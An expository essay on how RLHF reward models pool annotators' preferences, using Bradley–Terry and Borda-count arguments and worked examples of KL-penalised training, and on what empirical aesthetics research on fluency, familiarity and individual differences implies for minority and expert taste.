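# What empirical aesthetics implies for pooling human preferences into one reward

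## How many people's preferences become one reward

Companies that build AI systems for writing or image-making usually train them in two stages. A model first learns from a very large collection of existing text or pictures. Developers then adjust it using people's judgments of its outputs, so that it produces more of what those people preferred. For language models, the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgments come from annotators, whom developers pay or invite to rate or compare outputs. Developers usually train one scoring function on thousands or even millions of these judgments, and it gives each poem or picture a single number regardless of who will see it.

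Psychologists have measured differences in what people like, on and off, for about 150 years. Their field, empirical aesthetics, is the experimental study of what people like and why. Its results on how taste varies with training, familiarity, complexity and culture bear on whether a single scoring function, learned from everybody's choices, systematically gives too little weight to the tastes of experts or minorities.

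### From one choice to a trained generator

Suppose an annotator reads two short poems that a model wrote in response to the same request for a poem about rain. Poem A rhymes and scans, while Poem B is unrhymed and rather strange. The annotator picks A, and the dataset records the request, the chosen poem and the rejected one. It doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred A, and most methods also ignore who the annotator was. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the working assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicting choices are noisy readings of a common truth.

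When several annotators judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's answer, so a two-to-one split is recorded as a plain win and the disagreement is lost before anyone fits a model. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or reduce several answers to one label. They cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two datasets that kept the separate answers. Over 30 percent of the examples contained disagreement, and less than a quarter of that disagreement was pure error. Those datasets cover chatbot answers in general, and poems and pictures would probably produce more disagreement, if anything.

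The developer next trains a reward model, which learns from annotators' judgments to score each output. Another model then learns to produce outputs that score higher. A common method is to take an existing language model and add a final layer that outputs one number. *LitBench* (2025) describes a reward model of this kind for creative writing. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, built one for images from about 5 million votes on Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' outputs without knowing which model made which. A reward model of this kind scores each output alone. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that this requires assuming that a preference depends on the separate qualities of the two images and not on any interaction between them.

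To get from choices to scores, developers nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. If they are equal, the chance that an annotator chooses A is 50 percent. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 70 of 100 annotators choose poem A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85, which gives A a 70 percent chance. During fitting, each choice shifts the gap towards the chosen poem, and the shift is larger the less probable that choice was under the current scores. The gap stops changing when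 the 70 smaller shifts towards A cancel out the 30 larger ones towards B.

The formula has no term for the person choosing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's assumptions that there are no annotator effects and that one number captures everything relevant about an output, and adds that real data often violate them. Two very different populations of readers could produce the same 70–30 record for the two poems, and therefore the same scores. Every reader might waver and pick A seven times out of ten, or seventy readers might always want A and thirty always want B. The scores cannot show whether B is the slightly weaker poem for everyone or has thirty devoted readers. An even split is ambiguous in the same way. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population that does not care from one divided between strong and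 opposite preferences.

A pooled reward is a single score for each output, learned from many annotators' judgments without regard to who made which. Where annotators really do disagree, fitting this reward works as a voting rule as well as a measurement. Under ideal conditions, that rule is the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others, averaged over all voters and rivals.

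The last step trains the generator. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because a reward model is only an approximation. When Ban and colleagues trained an image generator on a preference score alone, the score kept rising while the real quality of the images levelled off and then fell. In RLHF the usual brake is a KL penalty, a term that keeps a model's outputs close to those of the model it started from. The generator then maximises

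$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where π gives the probability of each output y under the model in training, π_base gives the same for the starting model, and KL (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has moved from π_base. A larger β means a weaker brake. If training worked perfectly, the new probability of each output would be proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r(y)}$.

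This matters for anyone whose taste is in the minority. Suppose a starting model writes only poems A and B, equally often, and A scores 0.85 higher than B. At β = 1 the trained generator writes A 70 percent of the time, which happens to match the share of annotators who preferred A. At β = 5 it writes A nearly 99 percent of the time. B then appears only about once in seventy attempts, although 30 percent of annotators preferred it and the scores haven't changed. The starting model matters too, since an output it hardly ever produced needs a very good score to become common.

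### Empirical aesthetics

Empirical aesthetics began with Gustav Theodor Fechner (1801–1887), a German physicist and philosopher who had already founded psychophysics, the measurement of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. *Fechner (1866): The Aesthetic Association Principle* (Ortlieb, Kügel and Carbon, 2020) is an English translation of an 1866 article in which Fechner contrasted two ways of doing aesthetics. The established way, "from above", started with general ideas of beauty and art and applied them to particular cases. Fechner proposed to work "from below", starting with single experiences of what pleases and displeases and building up to general laws. The three methods were to have people choose among objects, have them make an object to their liking, or measure the things they already used.

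The best-known experiment used the method of choice. Fechner laid ten white rectangles of equal area on a black table, ranging from a square to a shape two and a half times as long as it was wide, and asked people without training in art which one they liked most. He wanted to test an older claim that the most pleasing proportion is the golden section, about 1.618 to 1. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, finds little evidence for that claim.

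In 1917 Thorndike complained in *Individual Differences in Judgments of the Beauty of Simple Forms* that researchers had looked mainly at averages and so made preferences seem more uniform than they were. Thorndike had 200 college students, nearly all women, rank twelve rectangles. The rectangle that ranked highest overall was the first choice of only 15 percent of them, and some students put the least liked rectangle first. Because each student ranked the rectangles only once, the study cannot show whether such differences last. Chamberlain cites more recent work by McManus and colleagues that found large and stable individual differences in preferences even for a shape as simple as a rectangle.

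Empirical aesthetics then remained a minor part of psychology until the Canadian psychologist Daniel Berlyne revived it. In *Studies in the New Experimental Aesthetics* (1974), he linked preference to physiological arousal and argued that people most like moderate complexity. Researchers have since proposed rival explanations based on familiarity and ease of processing, as well as larger models that combine features of the object with the viewer's history.

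Participants in empirical aesthetics studies rate items on a scale, put them in order, or choose between two of them, as annotators do. Many studies also have participants judge the same items again, which lets researchers separate taste from noise. Someone who prefers B to A both times has a preference, however unusual, while someone who switches may just have been guessing. Researchers can't make this check with a preference dataset that has only one answer per person per pair.

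### Liking, beauty, interest and quality

People's answers depend on what the experimenter asks, as Fechner found early on. In 1871 an exhibition in Dresden showed two versions of a Madonna by Hans Holbein the Younger side by side, while scholars and artists argued over which was the original. Fechner wanted to know which one made the better aesthetic impression, so he put out an album in which visitors could write down how the two compared. Bader (2018) reports in *Artists versus art historians?* that 11,842 visitors left 113 entries, most of them about which painting was genuine.

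Modern studies distinguish at least four things: whether a person likes an item, finds it beautiful, finds it interesting, or judges it to be good work. But they don't use these words consistently. In *Subjective Ratings of Beauty and Aesthetics*, "beauty" meant personal liking and "aesthetics" meant artistic value, and viewers of Western oil paintings rated impressionist pictures highest for beauty and classicist pictures highest for aesthetics. *Futurist Art* instead treats liking as the subjective question and beauty as the objective one. *Prediction of beauty and liking ratings for abstract and representational paintings* raises the concern that participants who rate "objective" value may only be guessing what other people will like. That concern seems fair, and it applies equally to an annotator asked which of two poems is "better".

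These questions also draw different answers in practice. *Statistical image properties predict aesthetic ratings in abstract paintings* compared ratings of how pleasing, harmonious and interesting images were. Ratings of harmony and interest were only weakly correlated (0.25 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). The averages also combined groups of participants with opposite patterns. In one group, people tended to find the more harmonious images more interesting (a correlation of 0.47), while in another they tended to find them less interesting (−0.34).

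Instructions for judging AI outputs often combine such questions. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), an AI judge must consider whether each story is interesting, original, coherent and free of clichés, along with "overall preference", and then give one ranking. Nobody can tell from that ranking how the judge weighed a smooth story against a surprising one. A finding about liking therefore applies to a reward model only to the extent that the people or models who supplied the choices were answering a question about liking.

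### What "underweight" can mean

The complaint that a pooled reward underweights some taste covers three different faults, which have different causes and different cures.

A majority vote can go against a minority's taste every time, even when everyone knows what they like and the votes are counted correctly. If twelve colleagues share one cake every Friday, and nine like chocolate while three like liquorice, they will have chocolate every week. Recruiting more colleagues with the same mix of tastes would not change the result.

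When all the judges share a bias, no way of counting their votes will correct it. Shoppers who compare televisions under bright shop lights may all pick the most vivid screen, then find it garish in their living rooms. Calling this a bias requires a standard outside the vote, such as what the same shoppers would choose after a month at home. Annotators who give each picture a few seconds could likewise all favor pictures they would like less after longer viewing.

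Averaging can also produce a compromise that nobody ranks first. If half the guests at a dinner want a very hot curry and half want no chilli, a cook who averages their requests serves it medium. Neither half has outvoted the other, and everyone's judgment of curry may be sound. Medium may well be the right choice when everyone has to share one pot, but a compromise is harder to defend for a generator that could make something different for each person.

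A pooled reward could have all three problems at once, and finding only that it scores some kind of work too low does not show which one is responsible.

Expert taste and minority taste need the same care. An expert is a judge with training or professional practice in the art, though studies define expertise differently. A minority taste is a stable preference that fewer than half of the judges hold. Most annotator pools contain few experts, so where experts disagree with everyone else, their taste is also a minority taste. But many minority tastes belong to people with no training, and on some questions experts agree with the public.

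Experts also disagree with each other. At Dresden, a group of prominent art historians declared the Darmstadt Madonna the true Holbein. A group of established artists answered that the Dresden picture must be the original because it was better balanced, its portraits were more beautiful, and no copyist could have improved on the master (Bader, 2018, *The Holbein exhibition of 1871*). Neither profession was unanimous. The painter Adolph Menzel sided with the Darmstadt picture, and the historian Jacob Burckhardt sided with the Dresden one, which scholars now attribute to a seventeenth-century copyist.

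## What averaging does to divided tastes

A developer can combine conflicting tastes into one score by averaging people's ratings or counting their choices. The two methods can produce different winners from the same group of people, and each can fail the minority in a different way.

### Thirty people and three images

Suppose thirty people look at a simple, a medium and a complex abstract image and rate each from 1 to 7. Twenty of them rate the images 7, 6 and 3. The other ten rate them 3, 6 and 7. These ratings are invented, though a real experiment on complexity inspired the two-to-one split. All thirty people would give the same ratings next week.

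The simple image's mean rating is (20 × 7 + 10 × 3) / 30, or 5.67. The complex image's is (20 × 3 + 10 × 7) / 30, or 4.33. Everyone gives the medium image a 6, so it has the highest mean, although nobody ranks it first. That result can be defended, because if the medium image is chosen over the simple one, twenty people lose one point each and ten people gain three points each.

Now suppose the developer asks the same people to choose between the images two at a time. In each pair, twenty people choose the simpler image and ten choose the more complex one. The simple image wins both its votes, and the ten people who prefer complexity lose every vote, whereas averaging the ratings produced a compromise.

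Both results carry over to reward models. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a model trained to minimize squared error on ratings gives each output its mean rating. A Bradley–Terry model trained on choices instead ranks outputs by their Borda count, the share of comparisons each one wins on average.

| Image | Rating from the 20 | Rating from the 10 | Mean rating | Borda count | Bradley–Terry score |
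|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 7 | 3 | 5.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Complex | 3 | 7 | 4.33 | 0.33 | −0.47 |

### Why choices lead to the Borda count

In the earlier example of two poems, fitting stopped when the pull of A's wins cancelled out the pull of its losses. With more outputs the same balance must hold for each one, and it does when the win rate that the model predicts for an output, averaged over its rivals, equals its win rate in the data. In symbols, for any output y,

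$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}\right]$$

where z is a rival drawn at random from the pool of outputs, and an output drawn against itself counts as half a win. The right-hand side goes up whenever r(y) goes up, and apart from r(y) it is the same formula for every output. An output with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score, which is the theorem.

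The same equation gives the scores in the table. Swapping the simple and complex images and reversing every vote leaves the record as it was, so the medium image must sit exactly halfway between the other two. Call each gap d. The simple image wins two-thirds of its comparisons with each rival, so its two predicted win rates must add up to four-thirds:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} + \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2d}} = \frac{4}{3}$$

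The solution is d ≈ 0.47, which doesn't fit very well. It predicts that 61 percent of people will prefer simple to medium and 72 percent will prefer simple to complex, but the true figure is 67 percent for both. If all thirty people were wavering around one shared ranking, the Bradley–Terry model would predict the most lopsided result between the two extremes. Here that result is no more lopsided than the others, because the same twenty people outvote the same ten each time. This mismatch is a sign of the split, but ordinary training only finds the best-fitting scores and doesn't use the remaining error.

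The theorem holds under ideal conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the developer picks pairs uniformly at random, has unlimited data, and can give each output any score independently of the rest. Halpern and colleagues' shorter proof, sketched above, allows any method of drawing outputs for comparison, with the Borda count weighting each rival by how often it is drawn. They trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

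Real reward models fall short of these conditions, and the last one probably matters most. A real model scores every output with one set of parameters, so it can't raise one score without moving others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank an output below one that every annotator likes less. This can happen when the unanimous preference depends on a little-used feature, because the fit mostly reflects the majority of comparisons. The Borda count therefore describes what a reward model would do if it met all the conditions.

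### Borda count and majority rule

In the three-image example, the Borda winner is also the majority's favorite, but the two can differ. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a case with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green.

Three of the five people prefer blue to both red and green. But if each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins because nobody ranks it last. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these people's pairwise preferences scores red about 0.3 above blue, so it predicts that 58 percent of people prefer red to blue, when only 40 percent do.

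If green is removed, blue beats red by three votes to two and gets the higher score, even though nobody's opinion of red or blue has changed. By the more general version of the theorem, red scores higher than blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the outputs drawn for comparison, and that share depends on what the starting model produces. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger with generated text, where one answer can appear in dozens of near-identical versions and each counts as a separate alternative.

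The Borda rule tends to favor broadly acceptable outputs over polarizing ones, so critics say it favors the bland over the distinctive. An and Du (2026) argue more broadly in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a training objective is itself a way of combining preferences and can build in value judgments its designers never intended.

Majority voting can produce compromises too. Suppose 14 of the 30 people liked the simple image best, 13 liked the complex one best, and three liked the medium one best. If everyone in the first two groups ranked the medium image second, it would beat the simple one by 16 votes to 14 and the complex one by 17 to 13, although only one person in ten ranked it first. How evenly the groups divide determines whether counting choices leads to a compromise or to an outvoted minority.

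According to Halpern and colleagues, when developers keep only the majority's answer to each pair, the voting rule changes from Borda to Copeland, which ranks each option by how many head-to-head votes it wins. The majority in the color example would then get blue, but in the three-image example the data would no longer include the answers of the ten people who like complexity.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that seems to contradict the Borda theorem. When only one evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF respects pairwise majorities and picks the option that beats all the others, if there is one. But each majority is then just one person's label, so the result doesn't guarantee that the wider population would have voted the same way.

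### What a choice leaves out

A vote for the simple image counts the same whether the voter slightly prefers it or can't stand the alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this by writing the Borda count as an average of percentile ranks. An output's percentile rank for one person is the share of rivals that the person puts below it, and this replaces how much the person likes it. The simple image beats every rival for twenty people and none for ten, which averages to 0.67. The medium image beats half its rivals for everybody, so it gets 0.50, and its steady rating of 6 out of 7 is not part of the calculation.

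If everyone had rated the medium image 5 instead of 6, the votes and the Bradley–Terry scores would not change, but the simple image would have the highest mean rating, at 5.67 against 5 for the medium image. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can reliably recover the ranking by mean liking from choices alone, even with unlimited data.

They also simulated judgments of polarizing options. Each option had a value between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone agreed on that value. From 0.8 upwards, half the judges valued the option at twice that number and the other half at zero, so the mean was unchanged. The fitted scores followed the Borda count rather than the mean. An option at 0.9 has one of the highest mean values in the set, yet wins only half its comparisons, while an uncontroversial option at 0.79 wins about 89 percent. Work that some people love and others reject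 would fare the same way.

Ignoring strength of feeling can hurt a minority, but it isn't always a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its mostly well-off customers to leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. This saves the majority a few seconds of reading, but a minority may not find out how to pay for college. Giving strong feelings full weight would fix this case, but they warn that letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide could also be dangerous. Anyone who wants more influence would also have a reason to exaggerate their ratings.

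Pairwise choices also don't show who holds which taste. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the types of annotator requires rankings of at least three outputs, not just pairs. In a different group of thirty, ten people might rank the three images simple, medium, complex; ten might rank them simple, complex, medium; and ten might rank them medium, complex, simple. Every pairwise vote would again come out at 20 to 10 in the same direction as before, so the reward model would learn identical scores. But in this group, nobody likes the complex image best and ten people like the medium one best. A developer who saw only the votes could not tell whether anyone liked the complex image best.

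### How training enlarges a majority

So far the ten people have only a low score for their favourite image. What they actually see depends on the generator, and on the weight of the KL penalty that ties it to the starting model. That weight is 1/β in the formula for training given earlier, written here as w. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the trained generator's probabilities. At the best mix of outputs, the generator can gain nothing by shifting a little probability from one output to another. The reward minus the marginal penalty must then be equal for all of them:

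$$r(y) - w \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} = \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/w}$$

Suppose the starting model makes the three images equally often. Dividing the scores of 0.47, 0 and −0.47 by w = 0.5 gives 0.94, 0 and −0.94. Their exponentials are about 2.55, 1 and 0.39, which add up to 3.94, so the simple image's share is 2.55 / 3.94, or 65 percent. With w = 0.1, the exponentials are about 108, 1 and 0.009, and the simple image's share rises to 99 percent.

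| KL weight | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.008% |

Dividing the scores by w raises the odds to the power 1/w. The fitted odds of simple against medium are about 1.6 to 1. A weight of 0.5 squares them, and a weight of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power. At the lowest weight, the complex image appears about once in 12,000 attempts, even though the votes are still 20 to 10.

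In the row for a weight of 0.5, the simple image gets 65 percent, which is close to the two-thirds of people who like it best. But the complex image gets only 10 percent, although a third of the group prefers it, and the medium image gets 25 percent, although nobody prefers it. No KL weight can correct this. If the three images start with equal shares, the medium image's share always lies between the other two because its score lies between theirs.

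A generator trained on mean ratings would concentrate in the same way, only on the compromise. With scores of 5.67, 6.00 and 4.33 and a weight of 0.1, it would make the medium image 97 percent of the time. (The weights aren't strictly comparable, because rating points and Bradley–Terry scores are different units.)

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse", where training virtually disregards a minority's preference. Their simplest example has no KL penalty. If 51 percent of annotators prefer one response, its score is slightly higher, and a generator that maximizes expected reward will produce nothing else. Each output is scored separately, so there is no added reward for sometimes producing what the other 49 percent prefer. They also find that at a KL weight of 0.1, a preference of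 more than 70 percent becomes more than 99 percent.

Even when tastes are tied, training can end up favoring one option. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe three people whose rankings form a circle, so that red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. All three colors have the same Borda count. In practice, chance variation in training would leave one slightly ahead. If that lead were 0.1, a KL weight of 0.1 would turn an even three-way split into 58 percent for the leading color.

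Xiao and colleagues mainly blame the KL penalty, because it ties the generator to a starting model that has its own biases. Suppose the starting model makes the simple image 60 percent of the time, the medium one 30 percent and the complex one 10 percent. At a weight of 1, training then gives 73, 23 and 5 percent, so both the starting model and the vote put the minority at a disadvantage. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, and treats the penalty as only counteracting it. The formula supports both accounts. A stronger penalty protects a minority taste that the starting model already serves, but does little for one that it hardly ever serves.

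To test the idea, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models' preference between the two responses was very often close to 0 or 100 percent, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. This is weaker evidence about taste than it looks, because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. One of two texts is therefore nearly always far less probable than the other, especially if it is longer, and Xiao and colleagues suggest length as a likely cause. A model might also give a tiny probability to any particular strange poem and still write strange poems fairly often.

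Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the generator's output matches the choice probabilities implied by the reward model. The pure version sometimes produced nonsense, including one answer that kept repeating the word "thank". A second version applies the new term only to responses that are reasonably probable under the starting model, and it reduced the mismatch between generator and reward model by 29 percent for one model and 41 percent for the other. However, this restriction leaves out improbable responses, where unusual tastes are most likely to be found. A generator can also match the reward model without matching people. In the three-image example, a perfect match to the reward model would give the 50, 31 and 19 percent in the table's second row, so the medium image would still get nearly a third.

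### Errors that cancel and biases that remain

None of the thirty people made a mistake, but real annotators do, and averaging works well on mistakes that are independent of one another. If each rating is typically off by 1.5 points in a random direction, the mean of 30 ratings is typically off by about 0.27 points, and the mean of 3,000 by about 0.03. But if all the judges rate simple images half a point higher than they would after living with them for a month, the mean for those images stays half a point too high however many judges there are.

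When judges choose between pictures, a larger group can even do worse, because it is more likely to reproduce a bias the judges share. If everyone would prefer a complex picture after long viewing, but each judge has only a 45 percent chance of choosing it at a glance, a majority of 101 independent judges will pick it about 16 percent of the time. With 1,001 judges, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

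Training then amplifies the bias as it would a real preference. A 55 to 45 split gives the other picture a reward lead of 0.2. If the model starts out producing both pictures equally often and the KL weight is 0.1, that picture becomes 88 percent of the output. Researchers have since measured a general leaning towards typical text in annotators' choices, and training would amplify it in the same way.

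Giving more weight to reliable annotators is sensible when disagreement is noise, but it may not help when tastes are divided. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes variants of the Bradley–Terry model that multiply the gap between scores by a reliability number for each annotator. Someone who answers at random gets a number near zero and stops affecting the result.

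Weighting judges by reliability does nothing to correct a shared bias, because judges who all lean the same way look perfectly reliable. It can also be worse than equal weighting for a minority taste. In the three-image example, the ten people who like complexity choose the lower-scored image every time. If the reliability numbers can't go below zero, the best-fitting number for each of the ten is zero, so the method would discard their answers as noise even though they are completely consistent.

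### When pooling does no harm

If people's tastes are similar enough, pooling them loses very little. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by mean liking if individual departures from the mean are independent across outputs and have the same distribution for each, with a mild condition on its shape. Thirty people who all rate three outputs at around 7, 6 and 3, with some random variation, would fit this description. Their choices would reveal the shared ranking, and more data would make the estimate more accurate.

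The two groups in the example break both parts of the condition. Ratings of the simple image are either 1.33 points above its mean or 2.67 below it, while everyone rates the medium image exactly at its mean. The ratings are also linked across images, since anyone who rates the simple image unusually low rates the complex one unusually high. Divided tastes will usually follow this pattern, because people who disagree about one complex picture tend to disagree about others.

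Pooling is also harmless when the reward model's input includes whatever the disagreement depends on. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from that input, such as the annotator's identity or the question the annotator was answering. They trained reward models on a public dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer higher 52 percent of the time, and the one trained on harmlessness alone did so 4 percent of the time. The model trained on both, with no record of which question each annotator had answered, did so 25 percent of the time. Combining votes for the most beautiful picture with votes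 for the most interesting one could mix two standards in the same way.

A reward model can learn differences in taste that show up in the prompt, because it scores each output together with the request that produced it. If the ten people who like complexity always asked for "an intricate pattern", the model could learn that the complex image wins ten votes to none on those requests. All thirty people could then have an image they rate 7. But when people type only "an abstract pattern", the model can't tell the two groups apart, and the complex image still loses 20 to 10.

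## Experiments on ease of processing and familiarity

Collecting more votes can't remove a bias that all the judges share. The possible shared bias that psychologists have studied most is a liking for things that are easy to process. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) proposed that the more easily people can process an object, the more they enjoy it. This ease, called processing fluency, covers both recognizing an object and understanding what it means.

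### How ease turns into liking

According to Reber and colleagues, ease of processing feels good because it usually signals that the viewer is succeeding in recognizing the object, or has met it before without being harmed. People rarely notice where this mild pleasure comes from, so they take it as their reaction to the object.

In one experiment, the researchers showed people slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, such as a desk or a bird. Just before each picture, they flashed an outline of either the same object or a different one, too briefly for anyone to notice. After a matching outline, people recognized the picture faster and liked it more, although the picture itself hadn't changed. Another experiment recorded activity in participants' facial muscles. Pictures that were easy to process activated the muscle used in smiling within three seconds, well before participants gave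 a rating.

Winkielman and Fazendeiro tested whether people attribute the good feeling that comes from easy processing to the object itself. They put a word before each picture, and people liked the picture more if the word was related to it ("key" before a lock) than if it wasn't ("snow" before a desk). The researchers then played strange background music. Related words still raised liking among participants who were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, but not among those who were told that it might affect their feelings. The second group had another explanation for feeling good, so they stopped attributing the feeling to the picture.

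The theory also explains some older results about form. Palmer showed people the same dot patterns with the line of symmetry running vertically, horizontally or diagonally. The patterns contained the same amount of information, but people rated the vertical versions best and the diagonal ones worst. People also detect vertical symmetry fastest and diagonal symmetry slowest. But Chamberlain cites work by Huang and colleagues in which adults and four-year-olds both paid attention to symmetrical patterns, and only the adults preferred them. If ease were enough, the children should have preferred them too. Huang and colleagues suggest that adults like symmetry because they have seen so much of it.

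### Repeated exposure

The psychologist Robert Zajonc reported in 1968 that repeated exposure alone makes people like a neutral thing more, which he called the mere exposure effect. In *Subliminal Mere Exposure* (2000), Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc flashed images for five milliseconds each. One group saw 25 different images once, while the other saw five images five times and then reported being in a better mood. In a follow-up that James Cutting describes in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, people liked the repeated images most, but they also slightly favored new images of the same kind. This preference for similar images matters more for generated pictures and poems, which seldom repeat exactly but often repeat a style.

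Cutting (2003) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. He paired 66 Impressionist works from one early collection with 66 others, matching each pair for artist, style, subject and approximate date. He and an assistant then searched Cornell University's libraries and counted 4,232 appearances of the 132 images in 980 books. Adults tended to prefer the picture in each pair that appeared in more books. Their preferences were not related to how recognizable, complex or typical the pictures were, and children's preferences were not related to the book counts. In one pair by Cézanne, *The Hanged Man's House* appeared 165 times and a view of a farmyard 30 times. In the first study, 65 percent of adults but only 28 percent of children preferred the more famous picture.

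Publishers may reproduce the better paintings more often, and children may be poor judges of painting, so Cutting also showed pictures briefly to a class of students, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often. Afterwards the students chose the lesser-known pictures more often than students who had not been shown them. In three studies without the classroom showings, between 57 and 77 percent of adults preferred the famous version of Caillebotte's *The Floor Scrapers* to his other version, compared with 41 percent in the class. Different people took part each time, so some of that gap may be chance, but a few brief showings seem to have been enough to reverse the majority preference.

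### The average nobody had seen

Something new can also feel familiar if it resembles what a person has seen before. In a 2006 experiment, Winkielman and colleagues taught people two made-up categories of dot pattern. They then tested the same people on patterns that included each category's average, or prototype, which nobody had seen. People classified more typical patterns faster, and they liked patterns more when they classified them faster. In a related study, people wrongly remembered having seen the prototype.

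Vogel, Ingendahl and Winkielman (2020), in *The Architecture of Prototype Preferences*, repeated the design but added photographs. They made each prototype by placing eight dots at random on a grid, then moved some of the dots to produce 28 variations. Students saw every variation once, alongside a photograph that was always pleasant for one category, such as a puppy, and unpleasant for the other, such as dental treatment. The students then rated patterns without photographs from 1 to 9. The first experiment had 97 students and named the categories, while the second had 80 and never mentioned categories.

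| Experiment | Photographs | Unseen prototype | Variation seen before | New variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pleasant | 6.30 | 6.07 | 6.00 |
| First | Unpleasant | 4.01 | 4.13 | 4.20 |
| Second | Pleasant | 6.22 | 5.96 | 5.81 |
| Second | Unpleasant | 3.35 | 3.60 | 3.68 |

People liked the prototype best when the category had pleasant associations and least when it had unpleasant ones. (The gap between 4.01 and 4.13 could be due to chance.) Overall, typicality had no effect on liking. In a third experiment, which measured classification speed, typical patterns were easier to classify in both categories, but in the unpleasant category greater ease went with lower liking. This is a serious problem for any theory that says ease always adds pleasure. Vogel and colleagues suggest that a typical example calls its category to mind most strongly, whether the associations are pleasant or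 unpleasant. Even in the pleasant category, classification speed accounted for only about a fifth of the effect of typicality, less than the theory might lead one to expect.

The prototype is an average of items, not of tastes. In the earlier dinner example, nobody wanted the medium curry, but here a person choosing only for themselves may like the average best. A generator that makes very typical pictures may therefore give many individuals what they would choose at that moment.

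Typicality changed ratings by a few tenths of a point, while the photographs changed them by more than two points. But training can amplify small effects. In the first pleasant category, the prototype's mean rating was 0.13 standard deviations above that of a new variation. If ratings varied independently around their means, the prototype would win about 54 percent of pairwise choices, a gap of about 0.15 in Bradley–Terry scores. A generator that initially made both patterns equally often would, after training on those scores with a KL weight of 0.1, make the prototype about 81 percent of the time.

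### When familiarity lowers liking

All of Cutting's paintings were by admired artists. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment that included an artist critics despise, Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages and landscapes. They compared his work with landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, from the University of Leeds, describes the design. More than 100 students took part. During classes, one group saw some paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated all the paintings.

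Exposure lowered liking for the Kinkades but not for the Millais paintings, and the university reports that students liked those more. Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. They don't show how, but if repeated looking makes a picture's faults easier to notice, an annotator would rate a Kinkade too highly on first look.

Cutting replied that nobody can generalize from one bad artist to bad art. He said a proper test would need at least two good and two bad artists from the same period, and the two bad artists would have to give similar results. He also pointed out that, unlike his own study, this one did not have viewers compare matched pairs by the same artist. He readily accepted that exposure might work differently for good and bad art, and said he had never denied the role of quality.

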